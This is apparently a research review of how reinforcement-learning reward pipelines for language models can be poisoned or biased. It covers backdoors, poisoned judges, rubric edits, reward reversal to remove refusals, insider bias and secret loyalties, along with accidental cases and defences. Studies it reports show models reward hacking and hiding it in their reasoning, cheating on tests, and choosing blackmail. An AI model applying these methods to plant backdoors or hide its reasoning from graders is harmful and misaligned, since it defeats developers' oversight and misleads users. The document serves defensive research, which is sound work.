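Researchers disagree about how much wrong reference answers matter. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some earlier work found RLVR robust only because many of its "wrong" answers were right. In one widely used dataset, at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing these, Zhu and Kang found that training on entirely wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 percent lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the correct format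 alone. The wrong answers came from the same model they trained, so training reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make.

They also tried random numbers as reference answers, which left the model worse than before training. This is surprising if a wrong reference answer matters only when the model tends to give it. The policy may sometimes have matched the random number by luck. With the 16 rollouts per group that Zhu and Kang used, a single lucky match gets an advantage of about 3.9, which strongly rewards whatever poor reasoning produced it.

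The effect also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70 percent of the answers were wrong, while a Llama model learned the wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as the right ones.

All of these studies measured general damage, which requires the attacker to corrupt a substantial share of the data. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5 percent when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 percent when all of them were. Guo and colleagues' backdoor needed about 2 percent of the data because no clean prompt contradicted it. Comparing each reference answer with the policy's most common answer can expose errors. Yang and colleagues replaced a reference answer when the policy's majority answer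 was consistent and becoming more common, which raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 percent when half of the answers were actively wrong. This comparison would miss poisoned prompts whose reference answers are correct.

### When the reward ignores the poison

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks often has little effect on a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO on clean tasks hardly changed the success rate of the backdoor in their coding agents when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task.

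When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point, the rate rose from 6 to 12 percent in one model and from 34 to 42 percent in another, and hardly changed in the rest. Zhan and colleagues present this as a sign that reinforcement can amplify a backdoor, but leave the cause unresolved. Each figure comes from 100 tests with one answer each, so changes of this size could be due to chance. The reward did not encourage the agents to issue the malicious command more often.

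GRPO also had little effect on the pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied. Even when the trigger was a rare string rather than one that occurs naturally in file paths, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 13.8 to 10.5 percent. Testing a model only before and after clean reinforcement learning would therefore be a poor way to tell whether it contains a backdoor of this kind.

Reinforcement learning can still amplify the effect of poisoned demonstrations if they teach a behaviour that the grader rewards by mistake. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues in which demonstrations of reward hacking, making up about 1 percent of the SFT data, primed a model to reward hack under RLVR. Before starting RLVR, a developer can sample several hundred answers to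 training tasks and have a second checker or a person look for high scores that the model did not earn.

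## What can someone do who controls the grader?

Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor through the prompts and did not change the checker. An attacker with access to the grader can change the score by poisoning the grader's training data, altering its weights, or setting the reward directly. Poisoning the training data still requires corrupting a share of a dataset, but setting the reward directly does not.

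### Poisoning a judge

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 examples to rate responses from 1 to 5. They poisoned some examples so that the judge would give high scores to responses containing a trigger. The attacker also controls one of the models under evaluation, and that model adds the trigger to all its answers.

They compared three levels of access. With minimal access, the attacker publishes text that a developer may later collect. With partial access, the attacker is an annotator who also sets the scores. With full access, the attacker can also choose which examples to poison. This level represents an insider or someone who distributes poisoned weights. The table gives results for the most conspicuous of three triggers, with 10 percent of the examples poisoned.

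| Access | What the attacker controls | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Share of answers given the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3% |
| Partial | Text and score | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full | Text, score and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

Poisoning 1 percent of the examples, about 1,000, raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6, but this required full access. With minimal access, the two less conspicuous triggers did not raise the score.

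Even in the full-access experiments, the backdoor came from poisoned training examples. Someone who can replace a judge's weights doesn't need to poison training data, because they can install any judge they like. Comparing the weights in use with a trusted copy would reveal the replacement.

An accuracy test may not reveal that a judge has been poisoned. The clean judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5 percent of scores and the poisoned judges on 20 to 55 percent, so agreement was of little use for telling them apart. Poisoning was easier to detect in a judge that compares pairs. With full access, the attack raised that judge's preference for the attacker's model from 22.5 to 95 percent, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy on clean comparisons from 79 to 54 percent.

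Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10 percent of the training data for a small safety judge, which screens prompts for toxic content. Before the poisoning, the judge passed 45 percent of toxic prompts. Afterward, it passed 82.9 percent according to the paper's detailed results, an increase of about 38 points, though the abstract gives the figure as 89 percent.

The best defence was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. Tong and colleagues merged a judge that scores single responses with one that compares pairs. Both contained the backdoor, yet the merged judge never gave the attacker's model the top score, and that model's average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. Further fine-tuning on clean data was less effective, as the judge still gave the attacker's model the top score 6 percent of the time. Merging did not help in the minimal-access case,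 where the average score stayed at about 2.4.

These experiments used the judges only to evaluate outputs, not to train a policy. The attacker's model produced the trigger because Tong and colleagues had trained it to. A policy in reinforcement learning would have to produce the trigger on its own, and corrupting the grader alone was not enough in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

### Training a policy against a biased judge

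Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did train policies against a corrupted judge. They wanted to study the biases that judges have by accident, but an insider could tamper with a score in the same way. Their reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the score from an ordinary rubric-guided judge, $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on each feature twice, once on general instructions and once on health questions.

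The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did not learn to add blessings to answers to general instructions or to use the chosen format for health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these behaviours were too rare at the start, which fits the dilution account.

The policy learned a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, and it took more than 450 steps to emerge on both datasets. A bonus for naming the lender would probably also take effect slowly if correct answers to loan questions rarely named it.

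Learning the bias also made the model worse at its task. Training with the clean reward raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looked for the bias in the training logs by comparing rollouts from different steps, without access to the clean reward or the bonus. It found the bias in all six runs and located its start to within about 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the bias in three of the six runs. The comparison covered only runs in which the policy had learned the bias, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

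A corrupted grader can give more detailed feedback than one score per response. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the responses and a teacher model's probabilities show which tokens the student should have favoured. This can raise the probability of tokens the student did not write, so the attack depends less on the student producing the unwanted behaviour by chance. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports that teachers with a backdoor passed it on to clean students with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Transfer was weaker from a larger teacher to a smaller student when 3 or 5 percent of the samples were poisoned. Comparing the teacher's probabilities with those of an independent model could reveal the backdoor if some prompts contain the trigger.

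### Rewriting the rubric

Developers often revise a judge's rubric, and editing it requires no access to training data or weights. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied an editor who changes only the rubric. The editor has small samples from the benchmark the developer uses to check the judge and from the target domain where the judge will be used. The editor tries to make the judge less accurate in the target domain without lowering its benchmark score.

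In the worst case, a revised safety rubric lowered the judge's agreement with human labels in the target domain from 82.6 to 54.7 percent, while the judge's benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. The rubrics had a similar effect on two other judge models. Reading the revised rubrics would not have raised suspicion, because both people and language models preferred them to the originals in blind comparisons.

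Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on labels from the original and the revised rubrics. A separate judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the revised rubric in only 24 to 43 percent of comparisons. This policy was worse even on prompts from the benchmark, where the judge that produced the labels had kept its accuracy. In the published examples, it gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have helped, or refused harmless requests.

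These policies learned from fixed pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how the same rubrics would affect on-policy reinforcement learning. The attack made the judge's labels worse in general, so the experiment also doesn't show that an editor could make a policy do something specific, such as recommend a lender.

Common safeguards helped only partly. A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points of lost accuracy. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark roughly halved the loss in both helpfulness tests but recovered nothing in the worst safety case. A more direct check is to have people label a sample of the prompts used in training and compare the judge's accuracy on that sample under the old and new rubrics. A drop would show that the new rubric is faulty but not that anyone intended harm, because revisions aimed only at improving the benchmark score also lowered accuracy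 in some target domains.

### Bias that the rollouts don't show

A judge's scores can also carry a preference that has no visible connection to the text it scores. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write lists of numbers. A second copy, told to love a particular animal, chose which lists to prefer. The first model favoured that animal more than a control model did after training on these preferences, and less after training on the reversed preferences. The effect was weak for one of the three animals tested.

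Kim and Choi (2026) object in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting a neutral judge's scores, as this method does, isolates the bias far more cleanly than ordinary training would. They used GRPO with the judge's full score to train students of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote made-up words or numbers. The student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups.

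The changes were small. A typical one shifted the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 percent, and the animal the student named in its answers changed in only two set-ups. The reward was also unusual, because it was the likelihood the judge assigned to the text, whereas most judges give a rating. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student. Using a judge from another model family is therefore a simple precaution, and more useful here than reading the rollouts, which look harmless.

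### Reversing the whole reward

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker complete control and rewarded models for complying with harmful requests, using 64 harmful prompts without responses as training data. Afterwards, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fully complied with an average of 96 percent of new harmful requests. After SFT on the same prompts with harmful responses supplied, the rate was about 85 percent. Training on only ten prompts raised Llama 3 8B's compliance rate from 1.8 to 89 percent.

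The reinforced model also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.03 on harmful prompts, compared with 0.18 after SFT. A developer who looked only at KL divergence might miss that the model had almost completely stopped refusing. Training with a KL penalty still gave a success rate of 87 to 94 percent, so the penalty offers little protection when an attacker controls the reward.

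The damage was also hard to undo with the same kind of training. When Liu and colleagues restored the correct reward and retrained the attacked Llama model on the same 64 prompts, it still complied with 96.5 percent of harmful requests, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81 to 53 percent. A likely reason is that the model refused too rarely for GRPO to have many refusals to reinforce. Restoring a checkpoint from before the attack would be safer.

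These results give a rough upper limit on what control of the reward can achieve, but the attack was not covert poisoning. Every training item was harmful, so a content filter would flag the whole dataset. The new behaviour did not depend on a trigger, so a few harmful test requests would expose the trained model. The 64 prompts therefore can't be compared with the 200 that Guo and colleagues hid among thousands of ordinary problems.

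Microsoft (2026) describes a similar reversal of safety training, in which a single training prompt was enough to remove the safety behaviour of 15 models, according to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*. An attacker who writes the reward can also make it depend on a trigger. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a reward that favours harmful answers when the trigger is present and refusals when it is absent. Ordinary safety tests could miss this backdoor, but a reviewer could find the condition in the reward code.

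### A dishonest training platform

Many developers run RLHF on other people's software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical platform that secretly changes its users' preference data. The platform finds pairs on a chosen topic, flips some or all of their labels, and trains as usual. Users whose data does not cover the topic get normal results.

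In the experiment, the user wanted a model to produce less hate speech. The dataset had 6,192 pairs, a quarter of them on this topic. Flipping 25 to 100 percent of the relevant labels changed roughly 390 to 1,550 pairs, or 6 to 25 percent of the data. An annotator would find it hard to flip that many labels, but a platform that already holds all the data can do it with almost no extra effort.

One reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7 to 63.7 percent when a quarter of the relevant labels were flipped, and to 59.1 percent when all of them were. A user might not notice the smaller drop. The larger drop is about what one would expect if the reward model had reversed its rankings on the chosen topic and kept its accuracy elsewhere, assuming the topic was as common in the test data as in the training data. Testing the reward model on a few dozen pairs from that topic that the platform has never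 seen would show the reversal much more clearly.

The evidence that the attack changes the policy is weaker. Entezami and Naseh used PPO to train three GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters each. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to answers from the attacked models, but the pattern varied between models, and they reported no attack success rate. Users can protect themselves by training a second reward model on their own copy of the data with different software. If the platform is open source, they can also check its code for anything that alters labels.

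### How the cost changes

Each poisoned preference label takes work and carries some risk of discovery, and the labels may still produce only a weak difference in reward. An attacker who writes the score sets that difference directly. For the lender recommendation, this attacker needs no poisoned items if the training prompts already include questions about loans.

Even the size of the bonus can matter very little. Suppose all eight answers to the loan question are correct, and one of them names the lender and earns a bonus of $\alpha$. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of

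$$A = \frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,\alpha}{\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}}} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

If answers differ only in whether they receive the bonus, its size cancels out, so a very small bonus gives the same advantage as a large one. If the answers also differ in quality, those differences can outweigh a small bonus. A small bonus would be hard to detect from the average reward, but rescoring logged rollouts with a trusted copy of the grader would show a discrepancy whenever the bonus applied.

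An attacker who controls the score still needs the policy to produce the wanted behaviour sometimes. If they want a trigger that does not occur naturally, they also have to get it into some of the training prompts. The main difficulty is then getting access to the reward code, the rubric or the judge's weights and keeping the change hidden. This difficulty no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

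## Which parts of reward design could an insider bias quietly?

An insider who edits reward code or a judge's rubric has to keep the change hidden. No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe an insider deliberately biasing a commercial language model's rewards. The closest episode is perhaps from July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

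The best evidence therefore comes from accidents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each disclosed cases in which their own staff unintentionally changed what a reward encouraged. Some of these mistakes lasted for months, and an insider could make similar changes on purpose.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI's staff checked its responses for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

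The next big rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and mentions of creatures were concentrated in the one called "Nerdy". It accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared on average nearly 80 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other. The published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language but does not mention creatures.

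To find the cause, OpenAI took responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their scores with those of other responses to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets checked, whereas a signal with no such preference would do so in about half of them by chance. The percentage measures how consistent the preference was, and OpenAI did not publish how large it was.

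Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also reuses rollouts as SFT data, so later training could teach the habit again by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing the two words. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

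OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

The explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI reported no pair of training runs that differed only in this reward, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused rollouts. The case should worry developers because a reward with a legitimate purpose had a side effect that took about four months to trace, and the habit outlasted the personality it came from. Mentions of goblins were also conspicuous, while a lender's name in an answer about loans would look much less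 odd.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a faster and more serious accident a year earlier. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

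The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the positive test results. The same tests would probably miss a deliberate bias that users find pleasant.

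### The penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

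During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

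Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training.

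These errors may not have changed the models much. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly for other reasons. Still, an error in what the grader could access went unnoticed across three models at a company that publishes a lot about safety.

### How training can spread an unrewarded habit

Nobody meant to reward goblins. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a habit can grow when the reward doesn't mention it. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's responses, and let $\omega$ be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the text, then

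$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gain probability, for whatever reason. Suppose 5 percent of answers to the loan question name the attacker's lender, and an update makes those answers 10 percent more likely on average. Their share rises to 5.5 percent, even if they gained probability only because they were clearer than the others. If no answer names the lender, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero, which agrees with the account of dilution.

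An insider can bias a model by making the reward correlate with the behaviour they want, and several parts of reward design give them a chance to do this.

### Choosing the responses that annotators compare

An insider could bias the choice of which models write the responses for preference pairs, or how the pipeline samples those responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show what can happen when the responses are skewed but every label is honest. They used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better responses tended to contain a chosen keyword and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

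In 41 percent of the pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword, and in 0.12 percent, only the rejected one did. People who did the same task produced a similar imbalance, 36 percent against 1.3 percent. The annotators did not favor the keyword itself. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4 percent of the time. But a reward model trained on the pairs scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9 percent of such comparisons.

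Training with PPO or DPO then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19 percent to 100 percent. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses, without further training, raised it to 60 percent. This method also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, sexism, and a wish for self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased responses about equally good, the bias did not grow.

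An insider might create a similar correlation by having a strong model with the habit they want to reward write some of the responses and a weaker model write the rest. The mechanism is well supported, but the experiment used SFT to plant an unusually strong link between quality and the keyword. Nobody seems to have tested whether an insider could create a strong enough link just by choosing among existing models. Comparing the reward model's scores for otherwise identical responses with and without the suspected feature would expose such a bias.

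There is less evidence about the written guidelines that annotators follow. The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose revised rubrics made a language-model judge much less accurate on new prompts while its benchmark score rose. However, human annotators may follow instructions less literally than a judge model does. A developer who distrusts a change to the guidelines can have annotators label the same sample under the old and new versions.

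### Setting the weights between reward terms

Developers often add several scores together, and a small change in the weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1 and scores a flattering answer 0.2 points lower than an honest one. A second reward, from user ratings, scores it 0.5 points higher. With weight $w$ on the user ratings, the total difference is

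$$0.5\,w - 0.2$$

The honest answer scores 0.025 points higher than the flattering one at a weight of 0.35, and 0.025 points lower at 0.45. GRPO can turn even this small difference into a strong training signal, as it can with the small bonus for naming the lender.

A reward term's weight is just a number in a configuration file, and a reviewer may have no reason to think that 0.45 is worse than 0.35. Logging each term's score separately would show which answers win only because of the new weight. Short training runs at several weights would show what else changes, if somebody measures the right behaviour.

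The GPT-4o update suggests that such effects occur in practice, but it doesn't isolate them, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the weights or a run without the new signal.

### Writing the judge's instructions

The evidence that small changes to a judge can shift behaviour is stronger, because it includes controlled experiments. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus to the judge's score, and the policies they trained learned to praise themselves or use particular words. In the goblin case, a reward with an innocent purpose had a similar effect in a commercial system.

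An insider could also leave a known flaw in a grader unfixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to program through reinforcement learning, one with a weak grader and one with a strong grader. Only the model with the weak grader learned to cheat on the tests. A separate measure of deception about tool use rose during training in that model and fell in the other. Leaving a flaw in place creates no suspicious edit for reviewers to find, so a developer also needs people who try to get high scores by cheating and report how they did it.

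Before adopting new instructions, a developer can have the judge rescore a fixed set of old rollouts and read the ones whose scores changed most. This should catch a clumsy bias but is less certain to catch a subtle one. No published experiment seems to show how precisely an editor could steer a policy towards one company or person through a rubric's wording alone.

### Choosing the prompts

Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor with prompts that made up about 2 percent of the training items. Soubki and colleagues found that a checker that hasn't been tampered with and ordinary-looking questions can also teach a model an unwanted behavior. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt. They based the reward only on whether the model's answer was correct, and varied how often the suggestion was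 right from 10 to 90 percent of the time.

After 100 updates of 16 questions each, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A likely reason is that a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. The change predicted by the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

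The model was tiny and the measure of sycophancy narrow, so a stronger model that can do the sums may behave differently. Still, the result shows that an auditor could check every reference answer, find no errors and miss the cause. Testing the model on prompts that suggest wrong answers would reveal the sycophancy at once. To find the cause, a developer can compare each version of the prompt set with the previous one and look for new correlations between features of the prompts and the rewarded answers.

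### Selecting rollouts for reuse

When developers turn rollouts into SFT data, whoever selects the rollouts is choosing demonstrations for the next model. Their choices may matter more than the reinforcement learning stage. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers applied only the SFT stage to two pretrained Gemini models and compared the results with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

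In a follow-up, Google DeepMind looked at which SFT data caused particular traits. It trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 dataset, with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model tended to disbelieve the current date and to choose blackmail in a test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's own responses to the same prompts instead.

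Small parts of the data were enough to pass on a trait. Gemini's responses to prompts that mentioned dates caused the confusion about dates, and its responses to role-play prompts caused the blackmail. Each subset made up about 5 to 10 percent of the prompts. Yet removing either subset from a full set of Gemini responses had almost no effect, because related behaviour elsewhere in the data still passed on the trait. Gemini's responses to certain safety prompts raised the rate of blackmail even though they made up less than 1 percent of the mixture.

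This makes selecting rollouts one of the better-supported ways to shift behaviour, although these traits arose by accident and the results come from one model family. It also means that deleting every response that names the lender might not remove a preference for that lender. To check, a developer could replace one source of responses with another for the same prompts, retrain a small model and see whether the preference goes away. That requires a record of which model wrote each response and why someone selected it.

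### Could reward create a secret loyalty?

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or government. It can be active all the time or only when a password is present. The action can be fixed in advance, such as inserting one piece of code, or the model can select whatever action it predicts would help.

The goblin habit was very different from the more dangerous kinds of bias. It was simple, it appeared in ordinary conversations, and users noticed it. The GPT-4o update lasted only days. The public knows only about accidents that somebody noticed, so these cases are weak evidence of how often quieter ones occur.

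Reward also seems to spread habits beyond the conditions an attacker might want to confine them to. The goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, before PPO, the keyword appeared in 42 percent of responses when the prompt contained a chosen phrase and 12 percent when it did not. After PPO, it appeared in all responses to a general sample of prompts. This spread makes a bias easier to find, but it doesn't always happen. The backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted still depended on its trigger.

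The Gemini run gives more reason to worry about concealment. The penalty taught the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts, even though nobody had asked it to hide them. An insider who adds a bias and makes the grader penalise any mention of it might get a model that learns the bias and partly conceals it. The remedy is to keep the model's reasoning out of the grader's input and to check regularly that it is absent.

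Researchers have given small models narrow loyalties by fine-tuning them, but no published study appears to have instilled a secret loyalty through reward alone. Hahm and colleagues first planted their biases by SFT, and Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model. Wang, Hao and colleagues created habits by changing only the reward, but these involved superficial features of the text. A likely obstacle is that a model with no reason to favour a particular person would seldom, by chance, produce loyal behaviour that the reward could reinforce.

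Forethought is worried about what happens once AI systems do AI research and development as well as human experts do. A secretly loyal model that carries out most of a company's research could pass its loyalty on to its successors. In another scenario, an insider plants a password that removes a model's safety restrictions, then uses the unrestricted model to insert a loyalty into future systems. Forethought thinks testing a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but more capable models may hide one better. It describes its paper as a rough note with less confident conclusions.

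The note sorts research by how well a company has secured itself. Under Plan A, the company audits its finished models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C has only the audits. Forethought suspects that leading companies are now at Plan C. It would put about 55 percent of additional research effort into Plan B and 40 percent into Plan A, because companies may not have the records in place if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

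In 2026, other researchers proposed an agenda on secret loyalties that starts with building harmless test models with different kinds of loyalties. They want to use these models to find out which existing detection methods work, which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, and whether a defender can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. They also want to protect the monitors, if necessary by getting them from an independent source. For reward design, this would mean including at least one grader that the training team cannot edit.

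### Keeping records of the reward

Tamper-proof records stop an attacker from adding data and later deleting the evidence. The company can filter the recorded data before training, or search it afterwards if an audit finds something strange. Forethought wants such records early because the infrastructure takes time to build. It also recommends extra caution with data generated during training, which includes rollouts, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor the data to that model.

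To explain why a rollout scored well, a record would need to include the prompt, the response, the exact input to the grader, the score from each reward term, the weights, the judge's instructions, and the versions of the code and judge model. An independent team could then recompute a sample of scores, and any difference beyond the judge's normal variation would point to an undocumented change. This check would miss a biased rubric that the company had officially adopted, because the recorded and recomputed scores would agree.

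Redwood Research proposes a low-effort check on the grader's input, in which someone reads 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received and looks for anything that should not be there. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one affected episode.

| Share of episodes affected | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
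| 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 95% |

A hundred samples would almost certainly have included the larger of Anthropic's errors but missed the smaller one. An insider could confine a bias to a similarly small share of training. Sampling more heavily near the end of training and from newly added tasks would help. To cover more episodes, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that setting up a reliable process for catching such faults would take a couple of person-weeks.

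### Testing each reward term

Swapping names in a response can expose favouritism in individual reward terms as well as in a reward model as a whole. The rest of the response has to stay the same because, as Hahm and colleagues' results show, simply comparing responses with and without the keyword would mix the reward model's bias with a real difference in quality.

OpenAI's goblin audit compared responses to the same task without editing them. This found the suspicious reward, but it relied on people having already noticed the goblins. An auditor looking for a hidden bias has to guess what to vary. They can easily test hundreds of names, but not every combination of name, topic and trigger. Removing one bias may not be enough either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting biases one at a time redirects the optimisation pressure, so auditors have to repeat the audit after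 each correction.

A clean reference reward model is a good check against false labels or a secret bonus, especially if its data is separate from the policy's. It is weaker against skewed sampling. When Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models with no bias towards the keyword, the share of responses containing it still rose, because those responses were better. Independent second labelling has the same limit, because a second honest annotator would agree with the first. If the developer suspects that the judge's weights contain a backdoor, merging them with another judge's weights may weaken it.

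### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Some preference losses assume that annotators make mistakes. A simple version supposes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong. If $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the response marked as better, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

The robust loss is lowest when the gap is $g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.2 for an error rate of 10 percent. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the robust version limits how much any one label can influence training.

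It does not restore the right answer when an attacker swaps all the labels on one topic or trigger, and the best gap is still 2.2 points in the attacker's favour. *PoisonBench* likewise found a modest benefit from a loss designed for wrong labels. Such losses suit mistakes scattered at random, but they do not help when the labels are honest and the responses are skewed. The robust methods that Hahm and colleagues tested, including special reward models and repeated rounds of RLHF, did not stop the bias without making the responses worse.

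### Reviewing changes and testing the whole pipeline

Version control shows who changed a weight, a rubric or a filter, and when. If a second person has to approve each change, an insider needs either an accomplice or a plausible excuse. Both are standard practice in software and take little effort. But a reviewer of the Nerdy reward would have seen a reasonable attempt to encourage a playful style, because the problem was in how the reward scored real responses. A review should therefore include example rollouts whose ranking the change would reverse.

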